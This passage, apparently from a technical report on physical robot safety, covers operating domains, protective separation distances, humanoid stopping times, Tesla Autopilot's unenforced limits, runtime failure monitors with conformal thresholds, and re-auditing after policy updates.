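Even a careful reader can learn little about their own kitchen from an average. Separate rates for each condition help only if the company knows which conditions matter. Suppose the cup robot does well in nine test kitchens and very badly in the tenth, where sunlight falls on the table. If nobody noticed that sunlight was the cause, the company can only report on the sheet that the robot did very badly in one kitchen out of ten, which is still more useful than the average.

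Software updates can also make the documentation out of date. If a robot's maker replaces its learned policy, the printed success rates describe a policy that is no longer installed. The owner cannot assume that the new policy is better at everything. In the work of Srikanth and colleagues, retraining made a model much better at unusual instructions but slightly worse at the original ones. European law requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make this information easily accessible. Mavračić's policy cards carry a version number and can include an expiry date. If the specification sheet also carried the policy's version number, the owner could see when it no longer matched the installed policy, although new scores would still require new tests.

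Buyers also have no practical way to check the figures. At three cups a day, a household would need 100 days to complete the 299 clean deliveries that support a spill rate below 1%. For a claimed rate below 0.1%, it would need more than two and a half years, by which time the company will probably have changed the policy. The household would also be exposed to any spills during the test. A large employer could run trials before buying a fleet of robots, but a family has to trust the manufacturer or someone who has checked its work.

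People who have been hurt are in an even weaker position. In Xiangyang, the girl's mother asked repeatedly for the operator's qualifications, training records, the robot's operating logs and any investigation report. She said that nine months after the accident, nobody had produced any of them. These documents might have settled whether the operator had proper training and what command the robot received, but only if someone had kept them and was obliged to hand them over.

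### Training, timely warnings and enforceable rules

Most of this evidence comes from consumers and the public. Documentation should work better in a workplace, where an employer can train staff, test them, and keep everyone else away from the robot. The operations manager of one Chinese amusement park described such a system to China Newsweek, and it does not rely on spectators reading anything. Only four trained employees may operate the robots, and each show has a safety officer as well as an operator. The robots may not make large, fast movements while they interact with children, and staff clear the area before any big move.

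The manager added that the industry has no common standard, so operators don't know how much precaution is enough, and that these precautions depend entirely on self-discipline. The remote control is so easy to learn that beginners can start giving shows before they have learned to manage a crowd. The Xiangyang operator did this work full-time and still misjudged the distance. Training makes such errors rarer, but anyone who steers a robot for hundreds of shows will eventually make one, which is why the law calls for machines that tolerate foreseeable mistakes.

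Short warnings at the right moment avoid some of the weaknesses of a manual. Before lifting an open cup, the robot could ask the user to add a lid, which would take a few seconds and wouldn't require remembering the manual. The robot must warn selectively, though. Suppose it warns the user before 20 of every 100 deliveries, and one of those 20 would have ended in a spill. The user then hears 19 unnecessary warnings for every useful one and will probably learn to dismiss them. Better spill prediction would allow fewer warnings, but if the company could predict spills reliably, it could also have the robot stop.

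A robot can also announce what it is about to do. Under European law, machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy should, where relevant, respond to people appropriately through words, gestures or movements, and tell operators what they are going to do and why. The duty to communicate plans mentions only operators, but an announcement that bystanders can hear or see would help them too. If a robot says "I am bringing you the tea", the person has time to put down their phone and take the cup.

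Announcements help less when the movement is fast or the listener is a young child. A robot moving at two metres per second covers a metre in half a second, and announcing a kick may make a four-year-old more interested in the robot. Many learned policies also choose only the next second or so of movement at a time, so they have no complete plan to announce. Another model could describe the likely plan, but the arm might then do something else. A robot that has lost control cannot give a useful warning. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang, a month before the accident in Urumqi, and began to kick erratically while the performers around it backed away.

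Policy cards can turn a written restriction into a rule enforced on the robot itself. The amusement park's ban on fast movements near children could become a rule that denies any kick while a person is within three metres. A separate program would check each command against the rule before the motors received it. Only giving the card to the model that controls the robot would be much weaker, because learned policies can respond unpredictably to written instructions, as the searches for troublesome wordings showed. The operator should not be able to suspend the rule from the remote control. Mavračić's format allows temporary exceptions if somebody approves them, and a busy organiser might approve one for every show.

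A rule about distance from people is easier to enforce than one about open cups and electronics, because it needs only a sensor that detects people reliably and a limit large enough to allow for the robot's next movements. It would protect a child who doesn't know about the manual, even when the operator presses the wrong button.

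## Restricting where and how a robot may operate

A robot's operating domain is the stated set of places, conditions and tasks in which it may run, including limits such as a rule against fast movements near people. A well-chosen domain can make up for much of what a manufacturer doesn't know about the policy. For example, a manufacturer that can't explain why its robot spills things in some kitchens can still keep it out of them, as long as someone can describe those kitchens and a system can detect when the robot is in one.

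### Writing an operating domain

The concept comes from the car industry. ISO 34503, a standard for automated vehicles, sorts operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). It also distinguishes the conditions in which a vehicle can operate from those in which its owner will use it. A robot buyer has to compare the two, because a robot that can operate only on dry floors is a poor choice for a bathroom.

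For the cup robot, a domain could look like this. The values are invented.

| Condition | Permitted | Means of checking | Response outside the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Kitchen and dining room | Map and position estimate | Stop at the boundary |
| People present | Adults; no child within 3 m | Person detector | Stop and wait |
| Surfaces | Dry, level, hard floor | Owner's inspection, wheel-slip sensor | Stop and call the owner |
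| Light | At least 200 lux | Light sensor | Decline the task |
| Loads | Lidded cups up to 0.5 kg | Gripper shape, force sensor in the wrist | Leave the cup where it is |
| Tasks | Bring a cup, clear a cup | Fixed menu of commands | Decline the task |
| Speed | 0.5 m/s, or 0.25 m/s within 2 m of a person | Separate speed controller | Slow down |

The second and third columns matter equally. "Good lighting" is useless as a limit because nobody can program a check for it, but a cheap sensor can check for 200 lux. The check for children is much less reliable, since a detector may mistake a crouching adult for a child or a tall child for an adult.

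Limits can also depend on each other. In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a care robot that has to visit three residents' rooms. One room is off limits during a clinical procedure, so the robot skips it. The corridor to another is dim, and the robot's operating domain permits dim corridors only below a certain speed. The domain covers the physical surroundings, the state of the sensors, context such as the time of day, who may authorise what, and social norms such as privacy. Car makers can mostly ignore the last two, but a care robot may have to stay out of a bathroom while its camera is running, even if it is able to enter.

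### Deriving the limits from test data

Experts usually write the operating domain early in development, when they have little data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead construct it afterwards from recorded conditions. Each record becomes a point in a space with one axis per condition, such as light or load. Around each point i, they place a bell-shaped curve, αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The curve is wider where the recorded points lie close together. For any new condition x, the curves combine into one score:

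α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose a kitchen's light and load lie near two recorded combinations, whose curves give 0.6 and 0.5, and far from all others. The score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.75 the kitchen is inside the domain, although neither record alone would have been enough. Christensen and colleagues used held-back records to set the threshold so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If developers also have records of conditions that must stay outside, the program narrows the nearby curves until the score for each of them is below a fixed limit.

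They tested the method on simplified versions of ACAS X, the collision-warning system for aircraft, whose true domain was known. More than 99% of the test conditions the method admitted were in the true domain. But it admitted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part, mainly because the recordings didn't cover the rest. Drawing the tightest convex boundary around the data is riskier. In an experiment with a forbidden region in the middle of the data, that boundary wrongly admitted 54.7% of the test points in the region, compared with 4.2% for the new method and 0.55% once it had examples of forbidden points.

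These results measure how well the method reproduces a domain, and Christensen and colleagues stress that dense data do not make a condition safe. If the cup robot has spilled a thousand times in dim light, the data for dim light are dense even though the robot fails there. Somebody has to label the failures, which is awkward for a learned policy because the method does not accept the same condition as both inside and outside the domain. A policy such as π0 can succeed in one trial and fail in the next under the same conditions. An auditor would therefore have to choose a tolerable failure rate and measure the rate separately in each condition. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 300 failure-free trials per condition, so 50 conditions take 15,000 trials, or a month on an automated arm that runs 500 a day.

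ROBOGATE's risk model is based on success and failure, so it avoids the labelling problem. For the Franka arm, Kim proposes a friction coefficient above 0.49, a load below 0.94 kilograms and a joint position error below 0.01 radians. The limits are weaker in combination than alone. For an object at both the friction and load limits, Kim's formula gives a success rate of only 33%. To reach the 92% success rate that ROBOGATE requires of a policy, a 100-gram object would need a friction coefficient of 1.11, close to the highest value in the simulations. A 420-gram object would need 1.32, which is above that maximum.

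The load limit is especially loose. Kim estimates elsewhere in the paper that the success rate drops below 50% at 0.42 kilograms, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.75. The arm succeeded in only 21% of runs with loads just above the proposed limit. The formula averages over obstacles and object positions, so a tidy table might allow wider limits. Still, only 0.35% of the Franka settings in the first round of simulations met Kim's standard for safety, a success rate of at least 70%. When the data leave almost no safe operating domain, it is more sensible to change the gripper or the policy than to publish the limits.

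### Fences, geofences and limits on speed and force

A fence protects people whatever the policy does, but it prevents anyone from working with the robot. A light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening, lets people in but stops the robot when someone crosses the beams. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes this as the usual way in industry to stop a robot before a person can reach it.

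A geofence is a boundary on the robot's map that software prevents it from crossing. The software relies on an estimate of the robot's position, so the boundary has to lie inside the real edge. If the estimate can be wrong by 10 centimetres, and the robot travels 5 centimetres before it brakes and another 10 while braking, the boundary must be at least 25 centimetres from the top of the stairs. A geofence can keep the robot away from a staircase or out of a private room, but it does not stop a person, such as a toddler, from walking into the area where the robot operates.

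Where people and robots share a space, the robot must either avoid contact or make contact harmless. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) explains the two sets of rules for this in the specification ISO/TS 15066. (The main standard for industrial robots has since absorbed that specification, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).) Under one set, power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but only at a speed that depends on the robot's mass, its shape and the force each part of the person's body can tolerate.

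A simple model treats the body as a spring of stiffness k that absorbs all the energy of the collision. The highest permissible speed is then

v = F / √(m × k), with m = 1 / (1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

Here F is the permitted force. If F is 280 newtons for a blow to the chest, the stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's upper body has a mass of 40 kilograms, a robot arm with 10 kilograms of moving parts may travel at up to 0.63 metres per second. A 129-kilogram humanoid that walks into somebody as one rigid mass may travel at up to 0.32 metres per second, roughly a quarter of normal walking speed.

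Force limits also do little to address the hazards of what the robot is holding. The cup robot could nudge someone with a force well within the limit and pour hot tea over them, and a fork concentrates a small force on a few points. The restriction on loads has to cover these cases.

### The protective separation distance

The alternative is to stop the robot before anyone can touch it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula for the shortest permissible distance between a person and any hazardous moving part:

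S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Take a robot arm that moves at 0.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. With illustrative values for the other terms, the distance is:

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Human travel until the robot has stopped: 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| S_r | Robot travel before braking: 0.5 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.05 m |
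| S_s | Stopping distance once the robot brakes | 0.10 m |
| C | Intrusion allowance for how far someone can reach in before the sensor reacts | 0.20 m |
| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 m |
| S | Total | 1.09 m |

More than half of the total is the person's own movement, so stopping 0.1 seconds sooner would shorten the distance by 16 centimetres. Halving the robot's speed would take only 2.5 centimetres off its travel before braking, but it would usually shorten the stop as well, which is the larger benefit. The standard speed of 1.6 metres per second is a walking pace, and a child running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.20 metres in the same time, raising the total to 1.65 metres.

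Published separation distances vary widely with the stopping time. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for a small UR3 arm that takes 0.4 seconds to stop. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 0.236 metres for a larger UR10e moving at 5 metres per second, before adding the intrusion allowance and the error in the person's position. That example assumes the arm stops within 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds. Braking at a steady rate over the same time would take 25 centimetres, which would raise the result to 0.44 metres.

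If sensors track people continuously, software can shorten the required distance as the robot slows down, because a slower robot stops sooner. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that such methods let a robot keep working with a person only about 0.2 metres away. However, safety then depends on measuring the person's position correctly at every moment.

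### When stopping is not safe

These calculations all assume that a robot is harmless once it has stopped. The simplest way to stop most machines is to cut the power. Most machines that stand on the floor then stay where they are, but a walking humanoid falls over. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) calls gravity the defining operational risk for such robots.

Speed limits don't remove that risk. A 129-kilogram robot walking at 0.32 metres per second has about 7 joules of kinetic energy. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 1,000 joules. A robot 1.81 metres tall can also hit someone well beyond the 1.09-metre distance in the example above as it falls.

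A balancing robot must stay powered and keep controlling its legs to remain safe. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, examined what this means for safety certification. At Siemens, they built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell in which a Unitree G1 picked up and dropped small cubes. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something interrupted the curtain, a safety controller wirelessly commanded the robot to come to a balanced standstill.

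| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Controller receives the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Command travels by radio | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms before a timeout stops the robot |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but the longest times in their list add up to that only with the normal radio delay. With the longest radio delay, 192 milliseconds, the total is 1.27 seconds. A person walks 2 metres in that time, which is more than the depth of the cell. Using 1.27 seconds in the separation formula increases the required distance from 1.09 to about 2.7 metres, assuming a robot speed of 0.5 metres per second, steady braking over the final second and the same allowances as before.

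Braking harder doesn't reliably shorten it. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot must put that foot down before it can stand still, and an abrupt halt can make it fall. Ding and colleagues also interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot stood still within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and didn't fall. By the rule for clean records, it could still fall in up to 22% of such interruptions.

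The engineers could assess the curtain and the controller with established methods. On an ordinary machine, they could also assess the final component, a pair of switches that cut the power. A Siemens reference design lists 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours for those switches. In the humanoid, balancing software replaces the switches, and nobody has established a comparable figure for it. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the complete system meets the safety level of its components.

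### What replaces the fence around Digit

Agility had the same problem with its Digit robots. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an early version took its safety commands from a controller outside the robot and fell when communication failed. Agility then added an onboard safety controller and a Category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before the power goes off. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists the controller's safety functions at performance level d, the second highest of five levels of reliability. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it had deployed by then worked behind physical barriers. At the car-parts maker Schaeffler, for instance, Digit carried baskets behind plexiglass because it could not detect people.

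Agility Robotics announced the robot's successor, Digit 5, on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). "Cooperatively safe" is Agility's term for a robot that shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. According to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), Digit 5 is 1.81 metres tall, can carry 22.7 kilograms and weighs 129 kilograms, about twice as much as its predecessor.

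Several functions together replace the fence. An onboard NVIDIA computer runs software that detects people. If somebody comes too close, the robot can stop or sit down, as Claims Journal reports, and it gives visual and audible signals before it moves. Sitting makes sense for a biped because a robot that is already low and supported has less far to fall if its power fails. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, adds that FORT Robotics is supplying a handheld stop device and a system that extends detection to sensors outside the robot. Those sensors could help where a shelf hides a person from the robot's own cameras.

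Unlike a fence, nearly all of these functions protect people only if something detects them. If each of 150 robots meets a person 20 times an hour and works 20 hours a day, there are 60,000 encounters a day. A detector that misses one person in 100,000 would then miss someone about every other day. Most misses would be harmless, because the robot would be standing still or moving away. Showing that the miss rate is no higher than one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 encounters without a miss.

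There is much less public evidence than that. Neither *Built for the Real World* nor the articles by Claims Journal and Koetsier give a stopping time, a separation distance or a miss rate for Digit 5. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that Digit had passed a field inspection recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, but that was before Digit 5 and its work without barriers. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) introduced Halos for Robotics, a safety system whose components Agility is using, and an inspection lab that helps companies prepare for certification, which they must still obtain from third parties. Digit 5 will not ship until 2027, so Agility has time to publish its measurements. A buyer should ask for the longest stopping time in mid-step as well as the average.

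The gain in floor space is also unclear. Agility's chief business officer complained to the press about having to surround each robot with 10-by-20 plexiglass walls. If those are feet, the enclosure covers about 19 square metres. A circle with a radius of 2.7 metres, the distance calculated from the G1's stopping time, covers 23. But the circle moves with the robot, and people may walk through it, although this makes the robot stop. Digit 5 may well stop faster than the G1, which would make its circle smaller.

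### Tesla's Autopilot and the difference between stating and enforcing

A manufacturer can publish an operating domain and rely on users to stay within it. Tesla did this for years with Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that the steering function was for highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps instead of crossings, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

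In May 2016, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose rules, found in 2017 that the system had been operating on a road it was not designed for. It recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told the board that operating-domain limits did not apply to this type of system because the driver decides where to use it.

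The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which has the power to demand recalls, closed its first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in January 2017 without a recall. It opened another in 2021, after several Teslas crashed into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on the driver's attention, including extra checks when Autopilot was used away from controlled-access highways. The update did not restrict Autopilot to those highways.

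When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. One concern was that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada and concentrated on selling its more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also works on city streets. Earlier cars still have Autopilot. Tesla has therefore largely abandoned the restriction to certain roads without ever strictly enforcing it.

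Enforcement was technically possible, since General Motors introduced Super Cruise in 2017 to work only on highways the company had mapped. A similar geofence would have kept Autopilot off the roads in Williston and Delray Beach, though it would not have prevented driver inattention on motorways. When a manual limits a robot to certain rooms or tasks, its maker also has to choose between enforcing the limit and relying on the user to follow it. The European machinery regulation gives manufacturers less room to rely on the user, because it requires them to design for foreseeable misuse.

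### Conditions that are hard to restrict

Operating limits are easier to define for roads than for homes, because roads have standard markings and official categories. A home can change within minutes when somebody moves a chair, leaves a wet towel on the floor or invites children to a party. A long list of conditions doesn't solve this problem, because the robot may work only when all of them hold. If each of 20 conditions holds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 hold only about 67% of the time, and the robot is out of service for the remaining third.

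Some conditions are also impossible for the robot to observe in advance. Friction is the most important condition in Kim's model, but a camera can't measure it, and by the time the cup slips it is too late to decline the task. The practical solution is to replace such a condition with something the manufacturer controls. Kim suggests rubber-coated grippers for friction and regular calibration for joint error. The cup robot could accept only the cup it came with, whose weight and surface the manufacturer has measured. The manufacturer can't control a visitor's poor hearing or a child's intention to grab the robot's arm, so the limits on speed and distance have to be strict enough for people the robot has no information about.

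Stricter limits reduce what the robot can do. If people come within the protective distance 20 times an hour and each stop lasts 30 seconds, the robot loses 10 minutes of every hour. In a small kitchen, where 2.7 metres may reach from wall to wall, a humanoid with the G1's stopping time could hardly work while someone is cooking. Owners who find the stops annoying will look for a way to switch them off. Slowing down as a person approaches loses less time than stopping, as does using a wheeled robot, which can cut its power without falling over.

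A manufacturer can also start with a narrow domain and widen it as evidence grows. Agility plans to move from factories to restricted areas in hospitals and shops, where trained staff work, and only later to public places and homes. It expects each step to require better technology and more evidence. This order makes sense if the manufacturer tests the robot under the new conditions before each extension, because a robot that has worked for years among trained warehouse staff may never have been near a toddler.

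## Monitoring after release and auditing again after changes

Conditions around a robot keep changing after its audit, so the robot may begin to fail in ways the auditors never saw. A runtime monitor can catch some of these failures as they develop. It scores how unusual or inconsistent the robot's behaviour is, and replaces the policy's commands with a fallback action once the score exceeds a threshold. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) explains that roboticists put such a layer outside the controller because surroundings are unpredictable, sensors are imperfect, and small deviations can add up to unacceptable ones.

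A monitor that enforces a distance or a boundary can measure a physical quantity, but no sensor can measure whether a policy is about to drop a cup. Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of failure.

### Signs that a policy is failing

Many learned policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, and a policy that keeps changing its mind is often in trouble. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measure this with the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts:

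inconsistency = mean of (new plan − old plan)²

Suppose the old plan moves the cup 2 centimetres left in each of the next two steps, while the new plan moves it 2 centimetres left and then 2 centimetres right. The differences are 0 and 4, so the inconsistency, which is the mean of their squares, is (0 + 16) / 2 = 8. Two identical plans would give 0. The detector also uses the size of the planned movements, because oversized corrections often precede a failure.

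Other detectors flag unfamiliar camera images. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which trains a neural network on data from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The two networks' outputs nearly match on familiar scenes and differ more on unfamiliar ones, so the difference measures how unfamiliar a scene is. An unfamiliar scene may be harmless, such as one with a new tablecloth, so FIPER raises an alarm only if the policy's plans are also unusually uncertain. To measure that uncertainty, it samples many plans for the same moment and calculates how scattered they are. Plans that split cleanly between passing left and right of a laptop count as fairly certain.

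A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by putting the cup in the wrong place. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a dissertation with monitoring experiments first published in 2024, adds a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. In simulated tests where robots mostly failed in this way, comparing plans alone detected 44% of failures, and the combined system, Sentinel, detected 93%.

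The signs of failure also differ between policies. In the simulations that *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) analysed, π0 tended to repeat failed grasps, π0-FAST to swing its arm about and OpenVLA to stop moving. A monitor tuned to catch wild movements would miss a robot that freezes.

### Detection rates, false alarms and warning time

FIPER's results are averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Sentinel's results come from a real-robot task, pushing a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed runs.

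| Monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged | Average time of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% of the maximum run length |
| FIPER, threshold with a guaranteed bound on false alarms | 72% | 16% | 47% of the maximum run length |
| Sentinel, comparison of plans only | 80% | 10% | 9.8 seconds |
| Sentinel, with the vision-language model | 100% | 10% | 9.6 seconds |

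Sentinel's perfect detection rate rests on ten failures, so by the rule for clean records it could still miss up to 26%.

A larger share of alarms will be false in service than in a monitoring experiment, because a robot fit for sale should fail far less often. Suppose the cup robot fails in 2 of 100 deliveries. At the rates in the first row, FIPER would raise about 34 false alarms and 2 correct ones, so about one alarm in 20 would be real. With the stricter threshold, about one in 12 would be real, but FIPER would miss more than a quarter of the failures.

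Other results on real robots are weaker. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested several scores for detecting failures on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. The best score in each setting averaged about 74% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Huang and colleagues trained their detector in simulation and used it unchanged on a Unitree humanoid. It was right in 6 of 12 attempts to pick up a toy pear and 5 of 12 to pick up a milk carton, which is about as accurate as guessing. Two rival detectors did worse.

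Alarm times are also easy to misread. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector flagging every run immediately is useless, despite its excellent detection time. An early alarm also gives no warning if the failure began before it. Measuring warning time properly requires marking when each failure began. Ma and colleagues did this by hand for 1,500 simulated runs, and at its best setting their detector raised the alarm, on average, before the robot first went wrong. On tasks absent from its training, the better version for π0 scored a failing moment above a normal one in about 90% of random pairs, compared with at most 67% for OpenVLA.

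A warning has to come early enough for the robot to react. Ding and colleagues' humanoid took up to about a second to stop. The vision-language model in Agia's experiments took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable when a robot has stalled but too slow when a cup is tilting. Even comparing plans can be slow if the monitor draws many of them at each step. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for Agia's version with 256 plans, and about 0.04 seconds for their own score.

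All these detectors are designed to catch failed tasks, so a delivery that splashes the laptop still counts as a success. If such runs enter the calibration data, the monitor will classify splashing as normal. Calibration runs should therefore be harmless as well as successful. The trials in *RoboGrade* suggest that this requirement could rule out many of them.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

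Developers usually set the threshold by conformal calibration. They collect n successful runs and record the highest score in each. For a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these n scores, with

k = ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a 5% target, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee holds because, if the next successful run takes place under the same conditions as the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

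Using the highest score of each run is essential because the monitor checks the robot many times. If a developer instead chose a threshold that 5% of successful runs exceed at each check, 64% of successful runs would set off at least one alarm over 20 independent checks. FIPER's separate thresholds for each moment have this weakness, and they carry no guarantee for the run as a whole.

Small calibration sets weaken the guarantee too. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 5% takes at least 19 runs. With ten runs, even setting the threshold at the highest score guarantees only a rate of at most one in 11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues used ten runs for each of their real tasks, as did Agia, so neither could have guaranteed 5% there. The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might collect. With one particular set of 99 runs, the true rate can easily be anywhere between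 about 2% and 10%.

The calculation includes no failed runs, so it does not limit how many failures the monitor can miss. Even a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the guarantee. Agia notes that guaranteeing detection would also require calibration on failed runs. Developers can collect failed runs in simulation or on a padded test bench, but those runs would cover only the kinds of failure that occurred there.

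The guarantee also stops applying when conditions change. Römer and colleagues set false-alarm targets between 1% and 10%, but the threshold meant to meet them flagged 16% of successful runs. One likely reason is that the tests included altered objects and positions that were absent from the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues saw a stronger effect when they gave their robot a crumpled towel or one in a new colour. With thresholds from normal runs, some scores flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones. Some of these alarms were reasonable, because many of the successful runs were slow or jerky. New thresholds from successful runs in the changed setting worked better, but a family would have to supply at least 19 such runs for every setting.

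Developers can instead vary the conditions before release. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to a failure detector's training and calibration data. They scored the detector by F1, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real arm running π0, the average F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But more than half of the test runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. With π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for an alarm on every run.

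### What happens after an alarm

A controlled stop is the simplest fallback. For example, an arm holding a cup can keep it level and wait. But the right way to stop depends on the situation, and a fallback can itself injure someone. In October 2023, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over. That is sensible after most minor collisions, but she was under the car, and it dragged her about six metres. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, trace the dragging to software that misclassified the situation and started to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

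A simpler controller can take over where stopping is not enough. The cup robot might slowly lower the cup onto the nearest clear surface, following a short program that engineers can check line by line. The distance monitor has to stay active during this, because a child may step into the robot's path.

The robot can also ask a person for help, but it has to reach a safe state first, since people take seconds or minutes to respond. False alarms can also use up the helpers' limited time. If 150 robots each do ten tasks an hour and 5% of tasks set off a false alarm, the helpers receive 75 calls an hour. At two minutes per call, answering them is full-time work for two and a half people.

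A monitor can also trigger a handover to a more capable policy. In *AEGIS*, Josef Chen (2026) tested this in simulation with a small policy that failed 646 of 700 runs. A larger policy took over when a detector reading the small policy's internal activations predicted failure. This rescued 10.1% of the runs the small policy would have lost. Giving the larger policy about the same share of the steps without regard to the warnings rescued 4.6%, and random timing rescued 5.1%. The warnings therefore improved the timing of the handover, but about nine in ten failures remained.

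Interventions can spoil runs that would have gone well. Chen cites an experiment with language models in which corrections triggered by a very accurate failure predictor lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, because they disrupted good answers. In the robot test, the small policy succeeded in only 54 runs, so interventions could spoil few successes. They could spoil far more with a household robot that succeeds 98% of the time. Auditors should test the fallback like any other behaviour, by triggering it at random moments during ordinary tasks and counting the spills, falls and collisions that follow.

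### When an audit expires

Audit results describe one version of a policy on one robot, with certain loads, in certain places. A change to any of these can make the results wrong, whether or not the law counts it as a substantial modification.

| Change | What to test again | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New policy version | Every permitted task, earlier failures, monitor threshold | Tests of the person detector and of a fixed arm's brakes |
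| Learning on the job | The same, before each update takes effect | The same |
| Wear or repair | Joint accuracy, grip, stopping distance, a sample of tasks | Tests of how the policy interprets instructions |
| New load | Stopping distance, balance, spills and drops with that load | Results for the old loads |
| Moved furniture or camera | Tasks in that room, blind spots, monitor threshold | Results for unchanged rooms |

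A new policy version requires the most work, because retraining can repair one behaviour and damage another, as Srikanth's and Zhao's teams both found. Rerunning only the tests that the old version failed would miss this damage. The monitor also needs to be checked again. Huang and colleagues applied a detector trained on GR00T to π0.5 without adjusting it. Given the first quarter of each run, the detector scored a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one in only 58% to 70% of pairs, depending on the type of task.

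A robot that learns continuously would need a new audit after every update. Running 300 trials of a single task takes about 14 hours even on an automated arm, so a manufacturer could audit weekly updates but not hourly ones. The manufacturer can instead freeze the policy in use, collect data from the robots, and train and audit the next version before installing it. Learning during operation can also hide wear. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists learning from operation without concealing hardware drift as one of the tasks of large-scale deployment. If a policy learns to compensate for a loose joint, its success rate may stay high until the joint fails. A regular test movement that bypasses the policy would reveal the looseness. On an arm 80 centimetres long, the joint error of 0.01 radians that Kim proposes as a limit moves the hand by 8 millimetres.

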